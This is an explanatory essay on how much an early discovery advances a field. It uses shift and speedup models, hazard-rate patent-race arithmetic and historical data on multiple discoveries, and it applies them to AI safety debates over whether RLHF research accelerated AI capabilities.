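# How far one early AI advance moves the whole field: shift and speedup models

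## What it means for one early advance to move a field

Shift and speedup models describe how a field's later progress changes when one advance arrives earlier than it otherwise would have. The question applies to any field where discoveries build on one another, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued about it especially heatedly in recent years. If someone produces an idea two months early, all later progress in the field may also come two months early. Alternatively, only that idea may arrive early, or the field may start to progress faster and get further and further ahead of its original course.

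Suppose an invented field has five milestones, M1 to M5. A milestone is a named discovery, or a stated level of capability, whose arrival date can differ between two histories. In the baseline history, where nothing disturbs the field, it reaches M1 in January 2030 and the others on the dates in the table's second column. Now suppose a research group finds M2 in November 2030, two months earlier than in the baseline. M1 has already happened, so its date cannot change, but the dates of the later milestones can.

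| Milestone | Baseline | Shift | Single arrival | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | January 2030 | January 2030 | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| M2 | January 2031 | November 2030 | November 2030 | November 2030 |
| M3 | January 2032 | November 2031 | January 2032 | October 2031 |
| M4 | January 2033 | November 2032 | January 2033 | September 2032 |
| M5 | January 2035 | November 2034 | January 2035 | July 2034 |

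In a shift model, every later milestone arrives sooner by the same interval, here two months. In a single-arrival model, only the early idea moves and the other milestones keep their dates, perhaps because M3 depended on something unrelated to M2. In a speedup model, the rate of progress changes. The table's last column assumes that having M2 makes research faster, so that a year of baseline work takes eleven months. The field is then two months ahead at M2, three at M3, four at M4 and six at M5, and the lead keeps growing for as long as the faster rate lasts.

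Two quantities are enough to describe all of these cases. The own advancement is how much sooner the idea itself arrives than in the baseline. The pass-through is the share of that own advancement by which a later milestone moves. Together they give an identity:

change in a later milestone = own advancement × pass-through

A pass-through of 1 is a full shift, and 0 is no effect. In the speedup column, the pass-through from M2 is 1.5 for M3, 2 for M4 and 3 for M5. It can also be a fraction. If M4 depends partly on M2 and partly on a new generation of computer chips, getting M2 two months early might bring M4 forward by only one month, a pass-through of 0.5. The pass-through can be negative if excitement over M2 draws people away from the work that leads to M5.

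Pass-through always refers to a particular later milestone, so we can't say how far an idea "moved the field" without naming the milestone. It is always an estimate, because nobody can observe the baseline. When people are unsure, a pass-through of 0.5 for an idea that arrives two months early can mean either a sure gain of one month or an even chance of gaining two months or nothing.

### A gap in level and a gap in time

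We can measure one history's lead over another in two ways, which can give opposite impressions. The gap in level is how much more people know on a given date. The gap in time is how much sooner they reach a given level.

Suppose a field's knowledge stock (the accumulated body of usable ideas, measured by what it lets researchers or machines do) doubles every year, starting at 1 unit in January 2030. A second history runs two months ahead of this baseline, so on any date its stock is 2 to the power of one sixth, or about 1.12, times as large. The gap in level is 0.12 units in January 2030, 3.9 units in January 2035, when the baseline is 32 units, and 125 units in January 2040. This is a shift because the time gap stays at two months, but someone who plotted only the gap in level would see it growing exponentially and might well call it a speedup.

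In the opposite case, the second history gets the same 0.12 units of extra knowledge in January 2030, but that knowledge doesn't help anyone find more. The baseline keeps doubling while the level gap stays at exactly 0.12 units, so the time gap shrinks from two months at the start to one month after one year, sixteen days after two years, eight days after three and two days after five. Pass-through for milestones five years out is about 0.03.

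Both histories begin with the same advantage, but they diverge because the extra knowledge doubles along with the rest in only one of them. Economists use growth equations for the production of ideas largely to work out which history is closer to the truth.

When growth is steady, the time gap equals the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two levels. A 12% lead is worth about two months if the field doubles every year, four months if it doubles every two years, and one month if it doubles every six months. So knowing that a method made AI systems 12% better, by whatever measure, isn't enough to work out how many months it saved without also knowing the doubling time.

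### Advancements and speed-ups of a whole trajectory

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar distinction for human history as a whole in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. His curve tracks the value of humanity at each moment, but the part of his framework about timing applies to any curve, including one for knowledge.

An advancement, in Ord's sense, moves the future curve left by a fixed interval δ, so that new(t) = old(t + δ) and every level arrives δ sooner. This is a shift with a pass-through of 1 to everything that follows. It differs from the own advancement, which concerns only the early idea. A speed-up compresses the curve horizontally by a factor γ, so that new(t) = old(γt). Ord gives the case of γ = 1.01, where society achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so the lead grows from one year to ten. The speedup column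 in the table combines an advancement with a speed-up, with M2 arriving two months early and γ equal to 12/11 from then on.

In the idealised version, the curve jumps immediately to where it would have been after δ. Ord presumes that real progress would instead climb to the new level over a period about as long as δ, and that the simplification makes little difference. A shift therefore requires a period of faster progress, and it differs from a speedup in that the faster rate ends. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a shorter essay for the research group Forethought, he describes a brief burst that puts all forms of progress a year ahead, a lead that lasts after the burst ends.

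The baseline therefore matters a good deal, because many things that raise the rate of progress would have happened anyway. Ord calls such a speed-up overdetermined, and points out that whoever causes it now has only brought it forward, which is an advancement. For example, if a new research tool makes a field 1% faster, and someone else would have built the same tool ten years later, the field's lead over the baseline grows for ten years to about a tenth of a year, or five weeks. Once the baseline gets the tool too, both histories run at the same pace and the lead stays at five weeks.

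Ord thinks the agricultural revolution would probably have happened without any one group of early farmers, since it began independently in at least five parts of the world. Scholars disagree more about whether another industrial revolution would have occurred if the first had not. The phonetic alphabet was invented only once, so its inventors may have caused a speed-up that nobody else would have.

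None of this shows that a single idea in a single field behaves like a shift. Ord's advancement moves science, technology, institutions and social norms together, and he suggests that advancing them all by a year might take effort comparable to everyone now alive working for a year. He writes in the Forethought essay that if only some domains advance, the ones left behind might be expected to hold back further progress in the rest. An early AI method advances only a small part of one domain, and the chips, data or customers it depends on may be no further along than they were.

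### Does Maxwell's effect fade?

A reader of the chapter argued to Ord online that where researchers can measure an intervention's effects accurately, as in global health, the difference it makes shrinks towards zero. The reader thought a few centuries at most was the right horizon for almost anything. Ord replied with the example of James Clerk Maxwell, the nineteenth-century physicist who unified the theories of electricity and magnetism. If Maxwell had never made his discoveries, someone else probably would have made them later, but the discoveries that build on them would have come later as well. Ord doubted that Maxwell's effect would reach zero until people had discovered practically everything, or at least everything that depends on electromagnetism, though he allowed that it could easily diminish along the way. The reader was not persuaded, and asked why a few decades or centuries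 would not be enough to reduce it to zero.

Health programmes are a weak guide here because most of them bring people something that already exists elsewhere. Ord said in another exchange that he would expect the effects of work at the frontier of knowledge to be more permanent, especially in a sector that drives the others. But he was arguing from how discoveries depend on one another, and he had not measured how long that dependence lasts. If a rival theorist, or an engineer working by trial and error, would have reached radio in the same year without Maxwell's equations, the pass-through from Maxwell to radio is close to zero, however important the equations were.

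It is also ambiguous whether an effect that "goes to zero" means that the level gap closes or that later discoveries stop coming sooner. If the five milestones follow a pure shift and M5 is the last thing there is to find, then by February 2035 both histories contain all five discoveries and the level gap has closed. Yet each discovery from M2 onwards still came two months sooner, and people had the use of it for those two months. Ord's end point for Maxwell, when nothing downstream remains to be found, is the closing of a level gap. If the reader's fade within a few centuries applies to dates as well, the pass-through itself would have to fall, so that some distant discovery in electromagnetism comes on the same day with or without Maxwell.

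### Why AI safety researchers took up the question

This question is a practical one for AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of their work aims to make a system do what people want, which also makes it more useful and profitable. Nate Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, rejects the common defence that a project is good on balance so long as it advances safety more than capability. His simple model treats serial time as a critical resource, because some research has to happen in sequence and extra staff cannot replace the years lost when powerful AI arrives sooner. Safety work causes this loss only if the pass-through from the safety method to powerful AI is above zero, and the size of the loss depends on the size of the pass-through.

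The argument centres on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the effect of this and related training with a prompt that begins a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The untuned model gives the name and then rambles on about senators, executive orders and gambling law, while the tuned model answers in two short sentences. Lambert credits RLHF with enabling the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, though RLHF is now only one of several techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

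Safety researchers did much of the early work on RLHF, and the LessWrong post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* uses it as the standard example of an attempt to fix a safety problem that improved general capabilities by accident. What that did to later dates is in dispute. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, takes as the basic model of progress that "doing stuff earlier will allow people to do more stuff later", which is the intuition behind a high pass-through. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI, has argued that early gains also use up easy improvements and so slow the progress that follows, which would make the pass-through low. (Even on the narrower matter of ChatGPT's release, the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) contain estimates of one to four weeks from him and eight to sixteen from his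 critic Oliver Habryka.)

Ngo grants that a bottleneck elsewhere could in principle cancel an early gain. But he objects that people who defend speeding up one input to AI tend to assume that some other input will hold progress back, while their colleagues make the same case for speeding up that other input.

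## How much sooner one idea arrives when others are looking for it

Ngo's objection concerns pass-through, but we also need to know how much sooner the idea itself arrived, which depends on who else was looking for it. If a rival would have had the same idea less than a week later, then even a full shift brings everything that follows forward by less than a week. Economists have modelled such races since the 1970s, and their simplest model uses only one number for each competitor.

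The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an idea not yet found will be found. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the economics of innovation, Gilbert (2006) prefers the term "success rate". Suppose a lab's hazard rate stays at 0.1 per month, so it has roughly a 10% chance of success each month, however long it has been trying. The chance that it is still looking after t months is e^(−0.1t), which is 37% after ten months and 5% after thirty. These waiting times follow an exponential distribution, whose average is 1 divided by the hazard rate, here ten months.

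When the wait for an idea is exponentially distributed, the expected time remaining doesn't depend on how long a lab has already searched. A lab that has searched for a year without success still has to wait ten months on average, just as someone who has rolled a die twenty times without a six is no more likely to roll one next than before.

When several labs search independently, their hazards add. If six labs each have a hazard of 0.1 per month, their combined hazard is 0.6 per month. The first discovery then takes 1.67 months on average, and each lab has a one in six chance of making it.

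### Two months or ten days

Suppose one of the six labs finds the idea today. The other five have a combined hazard of 0.5, so without the finder they would have needed another two months on average. The finder's expected own advancement is therefore

1 / (rivals' combined hazard) = 1 / (5 × 0.1) = 2 months

Because the process has no memory, this holds whether the discovery comes in the first week of the search or the third year.

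Now suppose a funder wants to know, before anyone has started, what it would gain by adding a sixth lab to a field of five. Five labs would take 2 months on average and six would take 1.67, so the gain is a third of a month, or ten days. With n labs of equal hazard h, the general formula is

1/((n−1)h) − 1/(nh) = 1/(n(n−1)h)

which for this example is 1/(6 × 5 × 0.1).

The two-month and ten-day figures are both right. The sixth lab finds the idea first only one time in six. When it does, the idea arrives two months sooner on average, and otherwise it arrives no sooner, so the lab's expected contribution is a sixth of two months, or ten days. The two-month figure applies once the lab has found the idea, and the ten-day figure applies when a lab is about to join. A researcher who cites the ten-day figure to defend a discovery already made understates its effect sixfold.

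| Labs searching, each at 0.1 per month | Average wait for the idea | Time gained when one lab has found it | Time gained by adding the last lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.3 months | 5 months | 1.7 months |
| 6 | 1.7 months | 2 months | 10 days |
| 11 | 4 weeks | 1 month | 3 days |
| 21 | 2 weeks | 15 days | 17 hours |

Both calculations leave out the lab that made the discovery entirely. If we assume instead that it only missed its lucky break today, all six labs would still be searching, and the discovery came 1.67 months early.

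The wait also varies widely around these averages. With five rivals, each finding the idea at a rate of 0.1 per month, there is a 39% chance that at least one would have had it within a month and a 5% chance that none would have had it within six months.

How much sooner a lab's discovery makes an idea arrive depends only on how quickly the other labs would have found it. Suppose one big lab has a hazard of 0.3 per month and five small labs have 0.06 each. If the big lab finds the idea first, it arrives 3.3 months early on average, because only the small labs were left to find it. If a small lab finds it first, the average gain is 1.9 months, because the big lab would probably have found it soon.

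### Patent races

This arithmetic comes from the economics of patents. In Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), each of n identical firms makes one upfront payment, and the size of the payment sets its hazard. The firms' completion dates are independent and exponential. The first to finish wins a prize of known value, and the others get nothing. The average time to discovery is 1/(n × the hazard of each firm), as above. In this model, as more firms enter, each one spends less, but the discovery still comes sooner. Each firm also spends more than would be best for society, because it ignores how its effort lowers the others' chances.

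In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) add a running cost that each firm pays until one of them wins, besides the fixed fee it pays at the start. With this change, each firm spends more when it has more rivals, which reverses one of Loury's results. The race ends sooner with more rivals, so a firm doesn't have to keep up a high rate of spending for long.

The difference matters for the ten-day figure, which assumed that five labs behave the same with or without a sixth. Suppose, as in Loury's version, that each of the five would have worked a little harder in the smaller field, at a hazard of 0.11. Then five labs would have taken 1.82 months and the sixth adds less than five days. If they would have worked less hard, at 0.09, as Lee and Wilde's version suggests, five labs would have taken 2.22 months and the sixth adds seventeen days. (The hazards here are invented, but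 the directions follow from the two models.)

Both papers model a single innovation only until someone finds it, so they cover own advancement but not pass-through. They also assume that firms know how hard the problem is and that the winner takes everything. The last assumption fits AI methods poorly, since labs have published many of them and rivals can copy them.

The distinction between an idea and its finder also affects how large a patent's reward should be. Shapiro (2007), in *Patent Reform*, considers two inventors who make the same invention at the same moment. The invention may be worth a great deal, but each inventor's contribution is zero, because society would have had it from the other. Shapiro describes, but does not propose, a system in which a patent would last only until someone else independently made the same invention. In the example of six labs, such a patent would last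 two months on average, which equals the finder's own advancement.

### When an idea ripens

A constant hazard doesn't fit ideas that are nearly impossible to find until a tool or an earlier result exists, and then become easy. Suppose instead that the rivals' combined hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.05 each month. The later a lab finds the idea, the less credit it should get for speeding up the field. A lab that finds it at the start is 5.6 months early on average. After ten months, when the hazard has reached 0.5, the gain is 1.7 months, a little less than the two months that a constant hazard of 0.5 would give, because the rivals' hazard would have kept rising. After twenty months, the gain is just under one month.

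A lab's own hazard may rise too, as it learns from failed attempts. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, writes it as

hazard = λu + γz^ψ

where u is the firm's current effort, z is the knowledge it has built up through past effort, and λ, γ and ψ set how much each contributes. Knowledge fades at a rate δ, so a firm that keeps up a steady effort sees z climb towards u/δ, and its hazard rises to a ceiling. If γ is zero, past work counts for nothing and we are back with the race that has no memory. We then need to know how far along each rival was, as well as how many there were.

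Rivals also react to one another. In Doraszelski's model, the firm that is behind eventually works harder than the leader, which can do less because of what it already knows. One of his examples is the Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998, and sped up sharply in 1999. Celera finished a draft first, in 2000, but its narrow lead understates its effect because its challenge had also made the project faster.

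### When labs find ideas together

The labs' hazard rates can be added only if each lab's chance of finding the idea is independent of the others'. In practice, researchers read the same papers, move between employers and try the same things at the same time.

Suppose each of the six labs still has a hazard of 0.1 per month, but half of it comes from the lab's own thinking and half from public events, such as a new paper that makes the idea plain to every lab on the same day. The total hazard of a first discovery is now six private hazards of 0.05 plus one shared hazard of 0.05, or 0.35, and the average wait grows from 1.7 months to 2.9. Without the sixth lab the wait would be 3.3 months, so adding that lab brings the discovery forward by about two weeks instead of ten days. It gains more time because the other five labs partly duplicate one another and so take longer to find the idea.

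Once a lab has found the idea, how early it is depends on how it found it. A lab that worked the idea out alone is 3.3 months early on average, while a lab that got it from the new paper is not early at all, since everyone else got it too. If we don't know which happened, the two cases are equally likely and the expected gain is 1.7 months, compared with two months if the labs were independent. If the labs' chances were perfectly correlated, all six would find the idea on the same day and no lab would bring it forward. *The simple economics of research portfolios*, a paper on how firms choose among research strategies, treats perfect correlation as an unsatisfactory extreme.

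### When nobody knows how hard the idea is

So far the hazards have been known numbers, but in reality people have to guess them, and using the average of the guesses underestimates the expected wait. Suppose the five rivals' combined hazard is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 per month. The average wait is 1.1 months in the first case and 10 months in the second, so the expected wait is 5.6 months. Using the average hazard of 0.5 would give only two months. For a given average hazard, uncertainty always lengthens the expected wait, because the slow cases add more time than the fast ones save.

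If two months pass and no rival has found the idea, the probability of the hard case rises from 50% to 83% and the expected wait to 8.5 months.

If the difficulty is the same for every lab, the finder's own success is evidence that the idea is easy, which lowers the expected own advancement. Suppose each lab, including the finder, has a hazard of 0.18 if the idea is easy and 0.02 if it is hard. A discovery on the first day is nine times as likely in the easy case, which brings the expected own advancement back down to exactly two months. If the discovery comes only after a long silence, the silence is stronger evidence that the idea is hard, and the expected own advancement is more than two months.

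| Months of silence before the discovery | Gain if the finder's success reveals nothing about rivals | Gain if all six labs face the same difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 months | 2.0 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 4.9 months |
| 6 | 9.9 months | 9.8 months |

Firms in a race may draw the same conclusions and act on them. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, model firms that don't know the hazard. As time passes without success, the firms grow more pessimistic, cut their spending and may leave the race. A long wait can therefore lower the true hazard as well as everyone's estimate of it.

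News of a rival's progress can have the opposite effect. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, points out that when a competitor reaches an intermediate stage, a firm learns that it has fallen behind but also that the problem may be easier than it thought. *The simple economics of research portfolios* cites an estimate that by the end of 1947 perhaps twenty-five organisations could have built a transistor simply from knowing that it was possible. Their hazard rate may have been much lower before the news. A competitor who catches up a month after an announcement might have needed a year without it, so the most useful gaps between independent discoveries are those where the second team hadn't heard about the first.

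### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that as RLHF became more important, it also became "increasingly overdetermined" that people would have developed it. One commenter replied that in that case his work had made no difference. The response was that doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. In the race model, "overdetermined" means that the rivals' hazard is high enough that one developer's work brings the idea forward by only a small amount, though still above zero.

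The AI safety company Conjecture disputed the premise. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that few machine learning researchers work at the cutting edge and that they were under little market pressure before ChatGPT, so good ideas could lie around unused. It warns: "Don't assume that something seemingly obvious to you is obvious to everyone." (Conjecture also argues that small early gains compound, but that concerns pass-through.)

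The two sides agree about how to measure the effect. A critic of Conjecture in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* says to estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress, which in the race model is 1 divided by the rivals' hazard. They disagree about the size of that hazard, which we can split into three factors:

rivals' hazard = people able to do it × chance that each tries it in a month × chance that a try works

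Suppose 200 people could try an idea and one try in four works. If each person has a 1% chance of trying it in a given month, the hazard is 0.5 per month and the average wait is two months. If the chance is 0.1%, the hazard is 0.05 and the average wait is twenty months. The idea is equally easy in both cases. "Obvious" usually describes how likely a try is to work, while Conjecture's argument is mostly about how many people could try the idea and how many of them do.

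One critic of Christiano, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, offered some evidence for a low hazard. The critic wrote that no capabilities-focused lab built its own RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, whose founders had come from OpenAI. That interval lasted about 29 months. If rivals had a constant hazard of 0.5 per month, the chance that none would build a system in that time would be less than one in a million. The chance would be about 5% at a hazard of 0.1 per month and 30% at 1/24 per month. The critic's observation therefore fits an expected wait of a year or two much better than one of two months.

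But this test assumes that the hazard was constant, and Christiano claimed it was rising. The test also counts only RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used a simpler method, training it on examples of good conversations. If so, the relevant hazard is for finding any method good enough for a popular chatbot, which must be higher than the hazard for RLHF alone. His critic doubted that the simpler method was good enough. He cited Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which people suspected had been trained without RLHF, and which he considered too unreliable to be a viable product.

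Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. Conjecture says the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on language models. A commenter replied that it became popular once models were good enough to benefit from it, that people inside the labs had discussed it many times, and that any delay had almost no effect on the pace of AI. Conjecture answered that several sources supported its account of where the idea began.

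Both accounts explain the long silence, but they differ on what earlier publicity would have done. If people had failed to try a good idea, telling them two years sooner would have made models more capable two years sooner. If the models were too weak to use it, the idea would still have arrived two years sooner, but hardly anything else would have. The dates when people learned of the technique can't show which account is right, but testing whether the older models reasoned better with it would help.

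Conjecture also warns that if every safety researcher excused their work because others would soon have done it, the small accelerations would add up. The race model supports this. In the field of six equal labs, each lab brings the idea forward by only ten days. But if three of them leave, the idea comes 1.67 months later, which is more than the one month you get by adding up their separate contributions, because each departure leaves fewer labs to fill the gap.

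How much this matters depends on safety researchers' share of the field. A commenter on Conjecture's post estimated that existential safety researchers make up something like 1% to 10% of all AI researchers, depending on the definition. If they supplied 10% of the hazard for an idea that would otherwise take two months, and all of them stopped, the idea would arrive about a week later. For RLHF, their share of the hazard was probably much larger than their share of the field, because they did much of the early work.

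## What the gaps between independent discoveries show

Conjecture and its critics disagreed about how soon the rest of the field would have found certain ideas, and neither side had a measurement. This kind of delay can sometimes be measured in past cases where two people found the same thing without knowing about each other. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, as Brian Potter recounts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. If Bell had not filed, the office would still have had Gray's papers by the evening, so Bell moved the telephone forward by a few hours.

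The same reasoning works for any pair of independent discoveries. If the runner-up knew nothing of the winner's work, the idea would have arrived on the runner-up's date without the winner, so the gap between the two dates is the winner's advancement. The average of such gaps over many similar ideas estimates the expected wait, which the race formula gives as 1 divided by the rivals' hazard.

### Why the visible gaps mislead

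Most rivals stop searching when someone publishes, so long gaps between independent discoveries are rarely observed. Suppose there are 100 ideas, each with a combined rival hazard of 0.1 per month, so that a second team would take ten months on average to find each one if nobody published. Each finder publishes after three months, and everyone else then drops the problem. In 26 of the 100 cases, a second team finds the idea within those three months, after an average of 1.4 months. A historian who averaged those 26 gaps would estimate the finders' lead at 1.4 months instead of ten.

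The remedy is to include the discoveries that no rival duplicated. The 26 pairs account for 37 months of searching by rivals who didn't know of the first discovery. The 74 single discoveries, which have no observed gap, add three months each, or 222 months, so most of the search time comes from them. The total is 259 months of searching for 26 duplicates, or about ten months per duplicate. But historians rarely know how long the beaten rivals searched, or whether anyone else was searching.

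Missing duplicates cause the opposite error. A team that learns another team got the result first may never write up its own work. If half of the 26 duplicates had left no record, the same calculation would have given 21.5 months instead of ten.

Publication prevents only some duplicate work. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy describes what happened when the US patent office began disclosing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted a patent. Lück and colleagues (2020) compared applicants from just before and just after the change and found that early disclosure reduced later applications that infringed on pending ones by 5% to 15%. Most such applications still came in, though some of those applicants may have been knowingly copying and hoping the examiner wouldn't notice.

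It can also be hard to tell whether two people found the same thing, or found it independently. Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, but the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea in 1926. The materials of 1926 would almost certainly not have allowed a working transistor, so the 22 years between them may not be a gap between equivalent discoveries. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after he had reverse-engineered a sample of Goodyear's rubber.

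### Lists of duplicates

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*) and that the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. On this view, a discovery is usually made only once because its publication stops others from making it independently. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts among Merton's more plausible arguments the idea that scientists worry so much about priority because they sense that rivals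 are close behind.

Merton also had better evidence. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other people later made them again. An unpublished result can't discourage anyone from working on the same problem, so these cases come close to showing what would have happened without him. Cavendish tested the inverse-square law of electric force around 1773, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it in 1785. Cavendish also worked out the relation between current and voltage in 1781, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it. Both discoveries may have been inevitable, but 46 years is still a very large own advancement.

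In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) said that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified because historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many people tried and failed. He warned that funding only one team to avoid wasteful duplication might make a discovery much less certain. He also thought that one scientist of genius was equivalent to many lesser ones. In the race model, such a scientist supplies a large share of the total hazard, so without them the idea would still come, but later.

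Merton also pointed out that colleagues often ignore a published discovery until somebody makes it again, and that several independent discoverers are more likely to get attention than one. This matters for measuring gaps because an ignored discovery affects later work only once the field notices it, which may be long after it was made.

### How often an idea turns up twice

A list of duplicate discoveries can't show how often duplication happens, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. Clancy collects studies that count both kinds of discovery. In 1966, Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had beaten them to a result, and 63% said it had happened at least once in their careers. Only 1.2% said it had happened on the project they were working on at the time. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their projects, which makes the chance of being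 beaten on a given project about 2.5%.

The cleanest count comes from structural biology, where researchers deposit their models of protein shapes in a confidential data bank before they publish. This let Hill and Stein see when two teams had finished the same work. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Painter and colleagues looked at new technical terms in evolutionary medicine. Of the 3,488 terms that lasted, 5.6% entered the field through more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this overstates the rate of independent discovery because one author may have written several of those papers.

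Other methods give far lower numbers. Bikard searched a database of 29.3 million papers and found 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that later authors habitually cite together as one finding. His method must miss many pairs, because it needs a lot of citations to spot one. US patent officials ruled on 1,329 disputes between rival inventors from 1998 to 2014, or about 0.02% of successful applications.

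Clancy then estimates how long an idea would go unpublished if its discoverer abandoned it. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody does so within twenty years. At 2.5% a year, the average wait is about forty years. He thinks important ideas are much more likely to be published by someone else, and uses 10% a year as an illustration. At that rate, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within twenty years drops to 12%, and the average wait to between nine and ten years.

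He has good evidence that important ideas attract more searchers, but not for the exact figure of 10%. Papers on proteins that two teams solved collected 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. The protein cluster with the most submissions had almost fifty times as many as the median cluster.

Potter's count of famous inventions supports the same conclusion. Using a Wikipedia timeline, he picked about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had tried to make each one. In 105 cases he found at least a plausible earlier description or a serious rival effort, and in 72 cases, or 38%, he found more than one success or near-success. Neither figure changed much with the period or the type of invention. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Lemley surveyed significant technologies and found that separate teams had invented almost all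 of them nearly simultaneously, and that the exceptions often came from accidents or mistakes.

Importance explains part of the difference between 3% and 38%, and time explains another part. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* counts more than thirty attempts to build a reaping machine in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831, before the American Cyrus McCormick first ran his. Those attempts show that many people wanted a reaper, but not that McCormick's was only a few months ahead of the next one that worked.

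Wars offer a check on this because they stop people from hearing about one another's work. During the First World War, scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, relative to their pre-war share. If most ideas had many potential discoverers, the two sides should have kept finding the same things, but Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year. The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in America who might help, before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Still, Clancy notes that the flood of Soviet results after 1990 had no obvious large effect on the amount or quality of mathematics overall. This fits his view that someone else would have found the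 biggest ideas, but mostly not the details.

### A single average hides most of the variation

Researchers can also count how many people found each idea. If ideas have an average of one discoverer and discoverers arrive independently, these counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which 37% of ideas have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more.

In 1986 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton built six computer simulations on this mechanism, adding complications such as a pool of ideas that runs out, scientists who hear about others' successes and failures, and ideas of unequal difficulty. Every version produced the same distribution of single, double and triple discoveries, but the versions differed in how many ideas nobody found, which he called "nulltons". This makes own advancement harder to estimate, because a lucky finder would be furthest ahead on the ideas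 that everyone else overlooks, and counting duplicates can't show how common those ideas are.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the Poisson pattern on a much larger scale, starting from over 40 million journal articles. They used a citation measure that is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on, which they took as a sign that the paper had displaced the older work. They selected 12,564 high-scoring papers with at least 100 citations each, and treated papers that displaced the same reference as multiple discoveries. The number of papers per reference had a long tail, with far more large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce. They saw the same shape in Merton's 264 historical cases, in Simonton's 1,434 and in 880 from the Protein Data Bank.

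A long tail would appear if rivals' hazards differ enormously from one idea to another, or if one discovery helps to set off the next. Either way, it is a mistake to apply one typical gap to every idea. Li and colleagues also conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but their measure is too loose to support this, because two papers can displace the same older paper without containing the same idea. As a check, they show that a displacing paper and its main reference share a field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance, but these fields are as broad as molecular biology.

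One of their examples is also doubtful. They say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick in 1953, although Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick finished their model. The study also doesn't report the time between discoveries, so it can't show whether a second discoverer was a month or twenty years behind.

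### Do singular discoveries matter most?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that people who want to change where a field goes should study the discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Gottfried Leibniz and Isaac Newton developed calculus at about the same time, so Wentworth thinks a third person would soon have found it without them. He compares such discoverers to the person with a baton in front of a marching band, who seems to be leading but doesn't choose the route. His contrasting example is Claude Shannon's information theory. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid the foundations about twenty years earlier, no crucial new tool had appeared since, and hardly anyone had made progress, which suggests that the theory might have come decades later without Shannon.

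One objector doubted that more than about five people alive in Newton's time could have invented calculus, so the fact that two did doesn't imply that many others could have. Another pointed out that small delays add up. If the runner-up had made every discovery instead, the world might always be several years behind and perhaps 5% to 10% poorer. A third thought that being slightly early could decide which of several rival technologies everyone adopts, as might have happened with electric and petrol cars.

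The objection most relevant to later milestones is that singular discoveries are often dead ends. One mathematician gave the example of John Conway's surreal numbers, an elegant system that nobody else was close to finding and that led to few further discoveries. Its own advancement may be decades, but if the pass-through to later work is close to zero, the field still advances little. A discovery made three months before anyone else would have made it could have moved the field further if everything afterwards depended on it.

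It is also hard to confirm that a discovery was singular. Shannon's rivals, if he had any, stopped when he published in 1948. Nobody made the discovery in the twenty years before that, which is good evidence that the yearly chance of discovery had been low, but doesn't rule out that it was rising.

### Cases from AI

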